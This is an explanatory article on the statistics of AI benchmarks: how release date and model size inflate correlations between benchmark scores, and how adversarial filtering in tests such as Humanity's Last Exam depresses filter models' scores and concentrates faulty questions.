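The ratio of two in the example depends on the assumption that release date accounts for 80% of the variance in each benchmark. That share is a little high for a single benchmark but about right for a broad index that covers many years. Krakauer fitted trend lines to five real benchmarks and found that date accounted for between 47% of the variance, on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), and 72%, on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). At those shares, a correlation of 0.30 among models released around the same time would rise to 0.63 or 0.80 when models from all dates are pooled. The 0.88 correlation with date in *The Price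 of Intelligence* corresponds to a share of about 77%.

Epoch AI gives much the same warning about its own correlations. One of its benchmarks, from the evaluation organization METR, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a person would need. It includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a long-text benchmark, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Epoch also accepted pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. Two unrelated benchmarks that share five models would reach a rank correlation of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time.

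A high pooled correlation therefore supports comparisons between generations of models much more than comparisons between contemporaries, which are the ones most buyers have to make. A model from 2026 that beats one from 2023 at coding is very probably better at science too. But if two models came out in the same month and one is slightly better at coding, the pooled correlation is a poor reason to expect it to be better at science.

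*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, with scores on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, for 34 frontier models released between June 2024 and March 2026. Most of the scores come from the models' developers. The correlation is 0.72, but predictions of the science score from the coding score are typically off by 8 points. The five best coding models are within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench, but their science scores differ by up to 9.1 points. On the trend line, a 1.3-point gap in coding corresponds to a gap of less than one point in science, so the coding ranking of those five models barely helps predict their science scores.

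### Taking out the release date

Krakauer controlled for release date in 19 models that had scores on the same five benchmarks, by subtracting the part of each score that release date predicts and correlating what was left. A single dimension accounted for 90% of the variance before this adjustment and 77% after it. All ten pairwise correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71. Models that score well for their age on one benchmark therefore tend to do so on the others, and release date alone does not explain the general factor.

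Krakauer also grouped the models by release date, using four benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.90 among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 0.73 among seven from the following six months, and 0.43 among four released later. Krakauer links the decline to the arrival of models trained to reason at length before they answer. That may be right, but four models are far too few to tell, and the newer models scored near the maximum on some of these benchmarks, which would weaken the correlations anyway.

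Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied the same idea to a larger table. The scores come from the 6 July 2026 version of a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests every model under the same conditions. The table has 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one level of reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks are economic, meaning that they imitate paid professional work or tasks with software tools. The main results use only the 96 configurations that have scores on all 12 benchmarks.

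The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, the part of the variation that the benchmarks share. After Zhu removed the effect of release date, its share was 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the data are compatible with no change. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points before seeing the data and reports that the test failed by 0.1 points.

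These percentages depend a good deal on analytic choices. Counting each model once, instead of once for every effort level, gives a drop of 24.1 points. The shares also assume three factors, although the standard rules for deciding how many to keep all supported keeping only one. Adjusting for release date is also crude. Newer models are better partly because developers have learned to build better models, and the adjustment removes that progress too.

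Zhu then hid one benchmark, such as GDPval, a set of tasks from real occupations, and predicted the models' scores on it from the other 11. One version used only a model's average on those 11, while another used three factor scores. For the four economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%. The gain is small, but its interval excludes zero. The factors did better than the average with linear methods, which predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

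The factor count suggested one dimension, yet three dimensions predicted better than one. Both results can be right because the two tests use different thresholds. A second dimension counts as a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the second dimension of a same-sized table of random numbers. With 96 rows, that random dimension is surprisingly large, at 1.57 times the variance of a single benchmark, and the actual second dimension reached only 0.91. The prediction test requires only an improvement larger than its margin of error, which a weak second dimension can provide.

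The gain suggests that a single average leaves out some information. It isn't evidence of a separate economic ability, because the three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better. Zhu advises buyers to compare models from the same release window, where the date trend cannot explain the results.

### Taking out model size

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Developers of open models usually publish this figure, so analysts can control for size instead of date. Ryan Kearns did so in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard that range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores come from 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning puzzles. Because these subtasks all belong to one benchmark, correlations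 between separate benchmarks could differ.

The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve to predict each subtask's score from model size, then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative. About a quarter of the original figure came from mixing small models with large ones. Size mattered much more for some subtasks than for others. It explained 52% of the variation in scores on "Ruin names", which asks for the funniest way to alter the name of a band or film, and 12% on "Web of lies", a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth.

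Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor in such data is largely a proxy for model size. An ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. When Kearns included size and allowed for S-shaped curves, two large factors replaced it, with 41% and 36%. But allowing for the curves without including size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the curves seem to have broken up the dominant factor with little contribution from size. A similar rescaling of Zhu's data had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 92%. A change of scale can move these shares so far that it is hard to put much weight on any one of them.

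The thousands of rows also make leaderboard results look more reliable than they are. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Because these versions are related, one popular family can dominate a correlation. Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the leaderboard's data and chose one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. On their account, a model's MATH score reflects both its overall level and something specific to MATH.

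### One pair of benchmarks, two opposite correlations

Removing the effects of date or size mostly weakened the correlations and left them positive. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports a pair of benchmarks, MATH and MuSR, whose correlation changes sign in a subset of models. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MuSR contains long stories, such as murder mysteries, that take several steps of reasoning to solve. Their rank correlation is about +0.5 across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but −0.64 in a subset of 188.

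The 188 models are those with public scores for every subtask, and well-known models are overrepresented among them. The leaderboard's six benchmarks form 15 pairs. The correlation between scores is positive for all 15 pairs among the 4,576 models, but clearly negative for six of them among the 188.

Model size can't fully explain why the correlation is positive across the whole leaderboard but negative in the subset, though the paper's introduction attributes the difference to size. Large models do better on both benchmarks, which raises the correlation across the whole leaderboard. But with size held constant, the correlation is still +0.32 across the leaderboard and −0.63 in the subset, so the 188 models in the subset must differ from the rest in some other way.

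Compensatory selection could explain this. If models became well known for excelling at one thing, the well-known models that are weak at mathematics will tend to be strong at something else. Training could also explain it, since a developer who works hard on mathematics may neglect stories. Sha and Zhao mention both selection and training style, but they cannot separate the two with their data.

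Other pairs have much more stable correlations. BBH and the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.96 in both the full leaderboard and the subset, and at 0.88 or more in every group Sha and Zhao tried, so reporting both adds little information beyond reporting one.

When two benchmarks are negatively correlated, their average also can't track both closely. Sha and Zhao prove that if the correlation between two benchmarks is ρ, no weighted average of them can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ) / 2) with both. For MATH and MuSR among the 188 models, that limit is 0.42. Averages can mislead even when all the correlations are positive. The model with the best average on the full leaderboard ranked 441st on MATH.

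Sha and Zhao use effective dimensionality to measure the number of independent ways in which models differ. With six benchmarks, it is 1 if the scores are perfectly correlated and 6 if they are uncorrelated and vary equally. The full leaderboard has a value of 1.7, about what six benchmarks would give if every pair correlated at 0.72. When Sha and Zhao sorted the models by average score, the value was 1.60 for the upper-middle group and 2.68 for the strongest models, a difference well outside the margin of error. The strongest models differed from one another in more ways than the upper-middle group did, perhaps because some developers had emphasized reasoning and others knowledge or following instructions.

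That would matter to anyone choosing among the top models on a leaderboard, because a single average would be least informative there. But the evidence is suggestive at best. Sorting models by their average selects on a sum of scores, which distorts the correlations within each group. The measure also doesn't distinguish positive from negative correlations, so it is low too for a group of models in which strength in one skill mostly comes with weakness in another. And the strongest models here are only the strongest open models on a leaderboard that stopped taking entries in March 2025.

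### Why is there a general factor at all?

A general factor remains after most of these adjustments, but it is unclear what it represents. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability makes the model better at everything, including tasks nobody thought to test. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

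In AI, skill at one task has sometimes come with skill at others and sometimes not. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could do nothing else. But early large language models, trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text, overtook specialized systems at one language task after another.

Psychologists have had a version of this argument for a century. They agree that scores on different human tests correlate, but as Krakauer describes, they disagree over whether the general factor causes these correlations or only summarizes them. On one view, the factor reflects something like mental energy or efficient neurons. On another, every test draws on many small processes, and scores correlate because the tests share some of them. A single strong dimension in the data is compatible with either view.

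Epoch used principal component analysis to look for patterns in benchmark scores beyond the general factor. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that captures the most variance, then the sum that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and the listed benchmarks all had positive weights. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models ranked high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and poor at visual tasks and very hard mathematics. The five highest-ranked models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

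Epoch filled in many missing scores using the scores of similar models, which tends to reinforce whatever pattern the data already have. This weakens the analysis, but other evidence supports the finding. Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with those the single index predicted. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite on both benchmarks.

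Epoch AI has since built separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. The method, described in *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates a model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. A model that scores 155 overall but 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model that scores 160 overall. By this measure, Claude models in most generations have been better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their overall scores imply, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

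Epoch's author counts Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and excellence in advanced mathematics did not follow by itself. That reading seems fair, but the evidence is slight, since a large shared ability with some specialization would produce the same data. The narrowing gap doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic may have started to work harder on mathematics, or general improvement may have raised mathematical ability too.

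*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. The four numbers predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did. However, only 6% of the table's cells contained scores, and repeated runs settled on different sets of axes until the authors added assumptions, such as that a new release in a model family usually improves on the last. The table also includes human test-takers. Most people find the abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science nearly impossible, while many models show the reverse, and no single scale can fit both patterns. Part of the case for four axes therefore comes from comparing models with people, which is weaker evidence of how models differ from one another.

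Better evidence would come from a benchmark of some unusual skill that no developer has trained for, as Epoch AI suggests. Models with a high general index should still do well on it in the deep world, while the index should be of little use for predicting their scores in the contingent world. Outsiders cannot easily run this test because they don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model. A developer could run a more direct test by training a model further on software tasks alone and checking whether its scores in mathematics, science and other areas also rise. Heavy spending on specialized training material looks like a sign of the contingent world, but it is weak evidence until someone shows how much that training improves other skills.

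Epoch's author suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the top models do badly on them. If so, the unusual skills that people hear about are mostly those on which models with a high general index still did badly, and the general factor will look weaker than it is.

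## What happens when questions are kept because models fail them?

Many benchmark builders use adversarial filtering, keeping only the questions that chosen models, called filter models, get wrong. This reliably produces hard benchmarks. But a score on a filtered benchmark does not estimate how much of a subject a model has mastered, and the question writers' mistakes accumulate in the final set.

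Benchmark builders start with candidate questions and the answers they believe to be correct. They run the filter models on every question, discard the ones the models answer correctly, and usually have people review the rest. In another version, people test each question on a model as they write it and revise it until the model fails.

### Two early filtered tests

HellaSwag, from 2019, is a multiple-choice test of common sense in which a model picks the sensible ending to a short description of an everyday scene. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the successor to SWAG, a similar test, built with better filter models. Language models also wrote the wrong endings for both tests. A test built this way can become easy as soon as much better models appear, because they may recognize wrong endings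 that the filter models could not tell from the right ones.

For Adversarial NLI (2020), paid writers tried to compose examples that a model would get wrong, and learned immediately whether they had succeeded. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first of three rounds used a model called BERT-Large, and the other two used the stronger RoBERTa-Large. In the later rounds, the model had also trained on examples from earlier rounds, so the writers had to find new weaknesses.

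### Building Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known filtered benchmark of recent years. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 outside contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They describe it in the Nature paper *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Its 2,500 public questions cover more than a hundred subjects, though 41% are mathematics. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

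*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested each question on several AI models and sent it to reviewers only if the models failed. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. All the models had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed.

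| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 70,000 | |
| Passed the model check | 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after expert review | 6,000 | 46% |
| Public set | 2,500 | 42% |

Writers could change a question and try again, so the 70,000 attempts represent fewer than 70,000 different questions. The organizers also kept a private set to check whether models had merely learned the public questions, so a candidate missing from the public set was not necessarily rejected.

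The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, one to three of them commented on each question and helped the writer improve it. In the second, the organizers and expert reviewers chose the final questions. Reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, which matters for the error rates below.

The benchmark changed after its release. Phan and colleagues announced 3,000 questions in January 2025, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes a version with 2,700. For the version with 2,500, Scale Labs in effect filtered the questions a second time, with different models. It used models with web search to find questions whose answers were easy to look up, removed those questions, and replaced some from a backup pool.

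### From under 10% to over 50%

At the launch, Scale AI announced that current models could answer fewer than 10% of the questions. The first eight scores in this table come from the Nature paper, and the last two are from Artificial Analysis, as of August 2026.

| Model | Role | Score on HLE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Filter model | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Filter model | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Filter model | 4.6% |
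| o1 | Filter model | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Not a filter model | 8.5% (text-only questions) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Later model | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Later model | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | Later model | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Later model | 54.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Later model | 55.5% |

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the two organizations that created HLE. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original HLE among its legacy evaluations. The increase from 55% on HLE to 68% on HLE-Diamond reflects both better models and different questions, so it is a poor measure of progress.

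The mix of questions also affects how models compare within HLE-Diamond. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning half, but they score 58% and 50% on the knowledge half. The four-point gap between their overall scores therefore comes entirely from knowledge. If four fifths of the questions had tested reasoning, the gap would have been less than two points.

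### Why a low launch score is partly built in

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) acknowledges that models' low scores on it are "partially by design". For example, if a model reliably answers 900 of 1,000 chemistry questions and a builder keeps only the ones it fails, the model will score 0% on the resulting 100-question benchmark. If the builder instead filters the same 1,000 questions with a weaker model that reliably answers 500, that model will also score 0%, on a benchmark of 500 questions. Both scores result from the filtering and don't reflect how much chemistry the models can do.

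Something similar happened with HLE. About 81% of the attempts did not get past the model check, presumably in most cases because at least one filter model found the answer. The same models then scored between 3% and 8% on the final set. The full set of attempts isn't a representative sample of expert questions either, because the writers were trying to defeat the models, with prize money at stake. Nobody drew either set at random from chemistry, mathematics or any other field. A score of 8% on HLE therefore applies only to the questions in it, and we can't convert it into a share of what experts in a field can answer.

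The same applies to easy questions when builders choose them with failures in mind. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for simple prompts on which a frontier model's failure would surprise people.

### A filter model's score rises when it tries again

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) kept an exact-answer question only if every model used for screening got it wrong. Yet not all of these models scored zero on such questions at launch. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a model that failed a question during screening may have just been unlucky.

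Suppose a benchmark builder has 1,000 questions in five groups of 200, and a model's chance of success rises evenly from low in the first group to high in the last. The builder runs the model once on each question and keeps the questions it fails.

| Chance of success | Questions | Kept after one failure | Expected right on a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 180 | 18 |
| 30% | 200 | 140 | 42 |
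| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 70% | 200 | 60 | 42 |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 170 |

The model scored 0% on these 500 questions in the filtering run, by construction. On a retest it scores 170 out of 500, or 34%. If its chances are spread perfectly evenly from 0 to 1, the figure is exactly one third. A question with a success chance of p survives with probability 1 − p, so the average chance among the survivors is

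∫ p(1 − p) dp / ∫ (1 − p) dp = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

The model is no better than before; its first score of zero was partly bad luck, which does not carry over to the retest. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to be less extreme when measured again. The effect is strongest for the 20 questions from the 90% group, which the model failed once but will nearly always get right.

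A second, equally able model also averages 50% over the full 1,000 questions, but the questions it tends to fail are unrelated to the ones the first model tends to fail. For the second model, the filtered questions are no harder than the full set, so it still scores 50%. A leaderboard would show it 17 points ahead of the first model only because the builder used the first model as the filter.

In practice, the same questions tend to be hard for different models, which reduces the unfairness. If the two models' chances of success are linearly related across questions, with correlation r, the second model's expected score is 50 − 17r percent. When r is 0.6, that is 40%. When r is 1, it is 33%, the same as the filter model's, so the comparison between them is fair even though both scores are misleadingly low.

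A stricter filter increases the penalty. If the builder keeps a question only after k failures in a row, the filter model's expected score on another try is 1/(k + 2), which is 25% after two failures and 14% after five.

HLE's filter used up to six models per question. If the chance of a correct answer had been spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the candidate questions, the models would have had an expected score of 12.5% on the questions all six failed, even if all six had found exactly the same questions hard. They scored lower, so most of the remaining questions were probably ones that these models almost never got right, either because the questions are very hard or because the official answers are wrong.

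Regression to the mean also can't explain why the best HLE score has risen from 8% at launch to more than 50%, because the launch scores were already a retest. Better models are the obvious explanation, but two other factors may have contributed. Newer models may have different strengths from the filter models, and their developers had access to the public questions. HLE's builders also warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

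### Does filtering change the ranking?

In 2021, Phang and colleagues tested how this kind of filtering affects model rankings, using 18 language models that are tiny by today's standards. They took four existing datasets, two of natural language inference and two of multiple-choice common sense, and filtered them with each model in turn. To do this, they used simple classifiers to predict the answers from the model's internal representation of each question, removed the questions that the classifiers mostly got right, and repeated the process for several rounds. They then compared all 18 models on every filtered set.

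Filtering with stronger models generally made the sets harder. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing would give about 33%, since there are three possible answers.

The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. A model that shared its base model with the filter usually fell several places, and none rose, although the weakest had no room to fall. Similarly, in Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa-Large was the filter model for the second and third rounds and scored well below chance on questions from those rounds. A model can do worse than guessing on questions chosen because it got them wrong, since it repeats many of its mistakes.

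Some of the reshuffling was due to luck rather than unfairness. Phang and colleagues point out that models close to chance level will change places at random. If 1,000 questions remain, two equally good models scoring around 40% will typically differ by about two points through luck alone. Eighteen models spread between 35% and 45% are on average 0.6 points from their neighbors, so much of their order would change even with a new set of questions of the same kind. Models consistently fell when their own base model was used to filter the questions, which is better evidence of bias because luck would have moved some of them up.

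The size of the effect for current models is less clear. *BenchBench* (2026) tests something related by having language models write benchmarks that other models then answer. Belonging to the same family as the writer had measurable but usually modest effects, and some of the generated tests preserved the established ranking much better than others. But a model that writes questions isn't selecting the ones it fails, so these results provide little evidence about filtering.

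HLE provides only weak evidence on whether filtering lowers the filter models' scores. DeepSeek R1, which was not a filter model, scored 8.5%, while o1, which was, scored 8.0%. The margins of error are more than a point each and R1 answered only the text questions, so a small penalty for o1 could easily have gone unnoticed. HLE used several filter models from three developers, which probably reduced any penalty because no single model's weaknesses decided which questions stayed. Phang and colleagues suggest such a mixed filter as a possible remedy, and recommend against judging a benchmark's difficulty by the scores of its own filter models.

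### Why faulty questions survive

A question with a wrong official answer has a good chance of passing the filter, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong and the question stays. An ambiguous question also has a good chance of passing, because a model may give a defensible answer that differs from the writer's.

Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 are faulty, and the filter keeps all 50 faulty questions and 20% of the 950 sound ones, which is 190. Faulty questions then make up 50 of the 240 in the benchmark, or 21%, compared with 5% of the submissions.

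With f for the share of submissions that are faulty and s for the share of sound questions that survive,

faulty share of the final set = f / (f + s(1 − f))

| Share of sound questions that survive | Faulty share of the final set, if f = 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 51% |

Filtering with better models leaves a larger share of faulty questions in the benchmark. Better models answer more of the sound questions, which then drop out, but they match a wrong official answer only by making the same mistake. If a builder repeats the process every year with the newest models and equally careful writers, the share of faulty questions will grow.

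In HLE, 19% of attempts passed the model check. If 5% of the attempts were faulty and all of those passed, they would have made up 27% of the questions that went to the reviewers. The 5% is an assumption, but the example shows how much depended on the review. Reviewers reduce the faulty share only if they reject faulty questions more often than sound ones, which is difficult in five minutes when the question is at the edge of a specialist's knowledge.

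Thorough checking after the filter would be worthwhile. In the example with 1,000 submissions, reviewers who caught four fifths of the faulty questions would cut the faulty share from 21% to 5%. Checking before the filter would give the same result, but reviewers would have to look at 1,000 questions instead of 240.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in their experiment. Five people had labeled each example in two of the datasets. The stronger the filter model, the less the labelers agreed on the examples that remained. Low agreement doesn't prove that an example is faulty, since careful people also disagree about hard cases. But when a benchmark records only the majority's answer, a model that gives a reasonable minority answer is marked wrong.

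Faulty answers also put a ceiling on the score. If 21% of the official answers are wrong, a model that never makes a mistake will score about 79%. A model that scores higher must be reproducing some of the errors, perhaps because it saw the answers in training.

### How many of HLE's answers are wrong?

Published estimates of the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) range from about 15% to 29%, but they cover different questions and use different standards. The highest comes from FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, which reported in 2025 that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflict with published research.

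HLE's own team, Phan and colleagues, found that experts disagreed with the official answer 15.4% of the time overall and about 18% of the time in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% would have been 25% with only one reviewer per question, so part of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from how much confirmation each team required before counting an answer as wrong. A lone reviewer will sometimes object to a correct answer, so 25% is probably too high. But 18% could be too low if reviewers tended to accept the official answer when they were unsure.

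A smaller check covers physics. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, wanted physics problems to study how well AI models spot errors in each other's reasoning. They started from 228 HLE questions and kept the 99 that had no images and needed an exact answer and several steps of reasoning. The official answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of these (16%), with a margin of error of about seven points either way because the sample is small.

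That 16% leaves out questions that were badly posed. Of the 90 questions intended for the main study, the team dropped 11 because they were inconsistent, too loosely specified or open to more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, depended on a maximum number of load cycles, for which engineers use both one million and ten million. Fourteen of the remaining 79 needed a corrected answer. In total, 25 of the 90 questions (28%) had a fault that could make a good model lose the point.

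The broadest check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. It accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up 73% of HLE, but they can't all be counted as faulty. Many of the revisions concern only the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and "uncertain" often means that the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to decide.

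The score changes better indicate how many faults matter. When Zhai and colleagues reran the models on the text-only questions of the revised benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40% to 48%, GPT-5.2 from 33% to 43% and DeepSeek V3.2 from 25% to 36%. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the text-only set. The same calculation gives between 24% and 29% for the other models. Some of these changes only repaired notation, so the share of wrong answers is lower.

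None of the seven models with reported scores on both versions of the full set overtook another after the revision, although some gaps narrowed. The faults had lowered every model's score by a broadly similar amount.

This audit has a selection effect as well. Zhai and colleagues had models try each question eight times and treated strong disagreement between the models and the official answer as one sign of a fault. Experts made the final decisions, but questions that models "failed" were more likely to attract attention, and correcting them will tend to raise the models' scores. The figures are therefore more likely to overstate the effect of the faults than to understate it.

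### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Benchmark errors also concentrate among the tasks that models fail in SWE-bench Verified, which nobody filtered adversarially. Engineers checked its 500 repair tasks before release. An automatic test determines whether a model's repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop using the benchmark, partly because models had seen some of the tasks in training and partly because of an audit of the tests.

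OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. It found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), such as tests that rejected correct repairs because they required details the task never mentioned. The 59.4% rate applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the full 500. The true rate may be higher, since the auditors did not check the other 362 tasks, but o3 solved those reliably, which means few of their tests can be rejecting correct repairs.

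These numbers fit the formula for faulty questions. If 16% of the tasks are flawed and o3 has trouble with all of them and 13% of the sound ones, flawed tasks make up 59% of its failures. As models solve more of the sound tasks, a larger share of their remaining failures will come from flawed tasks. A team that built a "hard subset" from the tasks o3 failed would have ended up with mostly flawed tasks.

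*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculated models' scores on five benchmarks after leaving out the tasks that an audit had flagged. Scores on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, rose by about 13 percentage points on average. On SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks they rose by several points, and some of the gain remained when the researchers left out only the tasks with major flaws. We would expect higher scores if the flags are right, because models mostly fail tasks that reject correct work. Scores would also rise if the audit had wrongly flagged difficult but sound tasks, so the gains alone can't confirm that the flags are right.

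### The case for filtering

Benchmark builders filter out questions that models answer correctly because ordinary benchmarks soon become saturated. By the time HLE appeared, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU. Even very hard benchmarks can saturate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, which leaves almost no room to distinguish that model from a better one.

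Good questions are expensive, so a builder who can afford only 100 should not spend 90 of them on questions that every model gets right. Suppose two models always answer 90% of the questions in a subject correctly, and on each of the rest the stronger model has a 60% chance of success and the weaker one 40%. A random sample of 100 questions will contain about 10 of these hard ones, so the expected scores are 96% and 94%. Luck typically moves that 2-point gap by 2.2 points. On 100 hard questions the expected scores are 60% and 40%, and luck typically moves that 20-point gap by about 7 points. Keeping only the hard questions therefore makes it much easier to see which model is better, but greatly exaggerates the difference between them across the whole subject.

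Filtering can be worthwhile for ranking models if the filter models are not in the ranking, or if the filter penalizes all the ranked models about equally. It works less well for measuring how much any one model can do.

A builder can also filter less strictly, by removing only the questions that every model gets right. Artificial Analysis does this with CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions. It dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts and scores models on the other 40. This filter keeps questions that a model failed once through bad luck, but it also keeps every question on which models differ. It favors questions with wrong official answers less than a stricter filter would, because many sound questions survive too.

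GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the 40 questions and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both would also solve the 30 easy ones, they would score 84% and 78% on all 70. Dropping the easy questions widens the gap from 6 points to 11 without adding any information about which model is better, since both get the same credit for them. It also cuts the cost of testing by more than two fifths.

The conversion from 72% to 84% is possible because Artificial Analysis published how many questions it removed and on what grounds. HLE has no equivalent, because its rejected attempts were never a fixed set of questions with checked answers. If builders keep their rejected questions, a filtered benchmark can later be reweighted to resemble the original pool.

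## Does success on questions that are hard for people carry over to easier ones?

Someone who can solve a graduate-level physics problem can almost certainly count the mugs on a table, so few examiners would test for that too. The same inference is riskier for an AI model, because different tasks are often hard for models and for people.

### Why the inference works for people

Human abilities tend to be correlated, and test items have a fairly stable order of difficulty from one group of people to the next. In 1944 the sociologist Louis Guttman described the extreme case, now known as a Guttman scale, in which anyone who gets an item right also gets every easier item right. Someone who scores 3 out of 5 must then have gotten the three easiest items right. Five items allow 32 patterns of right and wrong answers, but only six fit a Guttman scale, one for each score from 0 to 5. Real tests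 only approximate this pattern, since people slip on easy questions and guess right on hard ones. Guttman's rule of thumb was that at least 90% of the individual answers should be correctly predictable from the total scores.

The inference is also safe for people because nearly everyone can do the easy things. Suppose 20% of adults could pass a difficult exam and 99% can count the mugs in a photo. In the worst case, the 1% who can't count mugs would all be among the 20% who pass, and even then 95% of those who pass could count mugs. In general, if a share h passes the exam and a share e can do the easy task, the share of passers who can do it is at least

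(h + e − 1) / h

If only 60% of adults could count mugs, this minimum would be zero, and the inference would depend entirely on how strongly the two skills are correlated. Exams for people can leave out the basics because few people lack them, but nobody can assume the same of models without testing them.

### Two test-takers and five items

In this invented example, a person and a model get the same score.

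| Item | Share of people who get it right | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the mugs in a photo | 98% | Right | Wrong |
| Follow a route on a simple map | 90% | Right | Wrong |
| Work out a 15% tip | 70% | Right | Right |
| Name the bones of the wrist | 10% | Wrong | Right |
| Predict the product of an organic reaction | 2% | Wrong | Right |
| Score | | 3 | 3 |

The person's answers fit the Guttman scale perfectly. If we tried to reconstruct the model's answers from its score, we would get only one of the five right.

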